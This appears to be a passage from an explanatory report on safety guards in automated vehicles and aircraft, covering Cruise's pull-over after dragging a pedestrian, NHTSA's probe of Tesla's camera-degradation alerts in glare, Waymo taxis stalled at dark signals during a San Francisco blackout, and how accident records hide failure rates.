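The car detected the collision but responded wrongly. With a person underneath it, the only safe action was to stay still. Cruise explained in its recall notice that November that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which the car was meant to move out of traffic. That response is sensible for most minor collisions, because a car stopped in a lane can cause another crash.

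ASTM's coverage formula would miss this fault because it tests only whether some guard and some recovery work in a given situation. The taxi could detect a collision and stop, but it had no reliable way to choose between stopping and pulling over. When the position of an injured person is unknown, stopping by mistake and blocking a lane for ten minutes does much less harm than moving by mistake.

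Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, though Bloomfield and Rushby think its poor initial response to the incident probably contributed to the penalty.

### Tesla: an environment check that missed glare and dust

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating a guard in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver remains responsible. The system perceives the road only through cameras. When Tesla began to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system", which is meant to warn the driver when the cameras can't see well enough. This is an environment guard, with the driver as the recovery.

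NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed a preliminary evaluation begun in October 2024 and covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the guard did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before impact. In further crashes revealed by Tesla's responses, the driving software had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

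The guard and the driving software use the same cameras, so glare can cause both to fail at once. Radar would have given the system a second source of evidence about the vehicle in front.

Tesla began work on an update to the guard on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. By the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed. Tesla has also announced a way of processing the camera signal that it says eliminates the effect of glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed it or in which cars.

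NHTSA then upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026), up from 2.4 million.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA requires Tesla to state the delays that determine whether a guard like this can work: how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it first comes into view, how much longer it takes to alert the driver, and how much time then passes before it disengages. Tesla must also list the conditions the system cannot recognise and give the maximum detection distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Engineers could use those distances to do the same calculation as for the car in fog.

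Tesla's reply was due on 12 August, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying the American site Electrek. The report describes an engineering analysis as the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall. It adds that NHTSA is also examining a 2024 change that turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. Recovery depends on the driver taking over, and NHTSA suggests in its letter that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system had reached its limits, or that they had to act. A less noticeable alert may annoy drivers less, but it also makes them less likely to take over.

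### Driverless taxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked other traffic. The cars had detected the problem. Waymo explained that they treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. By the company's count, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that the replies were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service for the evening.

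This was a failure of the recovery, and a test with a single car would not have revealed it. The cars' requests for help are nearly independent on an ordinary day, but a blackout makes them arrive together. Suppose each of 500 cars needs a one-minute answer once every 500 minutes. The requests would occupy one remote worker on average, and a few more could cover the peaks. If a power cut makes every car ask once in ten minutes, the fleet needs 50 workers.

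Stopping to request help was safe for the passengers in each car, but it left other road users with a stationary car in a junction that already had no lights. If a safety case measures only collisions, these stops count as successes, even if one of them delayed an ambulance.

### What service records leave out

Accident reports can show how a guard failed, often with events timed to a tenth of a second. They are much weaker evidence of how often guards fail, because investigators usually examine only cases that end badly. Uber's one-second pause may have prevented many needless emergency stops, and Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre may have worked well after dozens of minor bumps, but nobody writes public reports about those cases.

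Lists of saves have the opposite bias. They leave out crashes in which the guard was out of action, like the one in South Korea, so twelve saves don't mean that the guard worked every time it was needed. They also leave out needless pull-ups, so the public counts don't show how often the guard interrupted pilots who were in no danger. LeClair and colleagues regard that frequency as decisive for whether people leave such a system switched on. They blame nuisance-prone warnings, which pilots ignore or disable, for some of the continuing crashes of light aircraft into terrain.

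Missing data on flying hours once delayed the F-16 guard. The system was working by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of an accident study. When Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed that study in 2003, it had "no denominators", because it listed accidents without the corresponding flying hours. After adding the hours, Mapes found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots reacting too late or being incapacitated, not from combat or mechanical faults.

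The Tesla investigation leaves both the number of crashes and the relevant mileage uncertain. NHTSA believes that limits in how Tesla recorded and labelled its data could have led to under-reporting, so the count of nine crashes may be too low. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage since July 2024, divided by driving mode and vehicle model, which would give a crash rate per mile of assisted driving. Assessing this guard requires the rate per mile driven in glare, fog or dust, but NHTSA doesn't ask Tesla to separate those miles. Nine crashes would be one per million miles if the cars had driven nine million miles in those conditions, but one per hundred million if they had driven 900 million.
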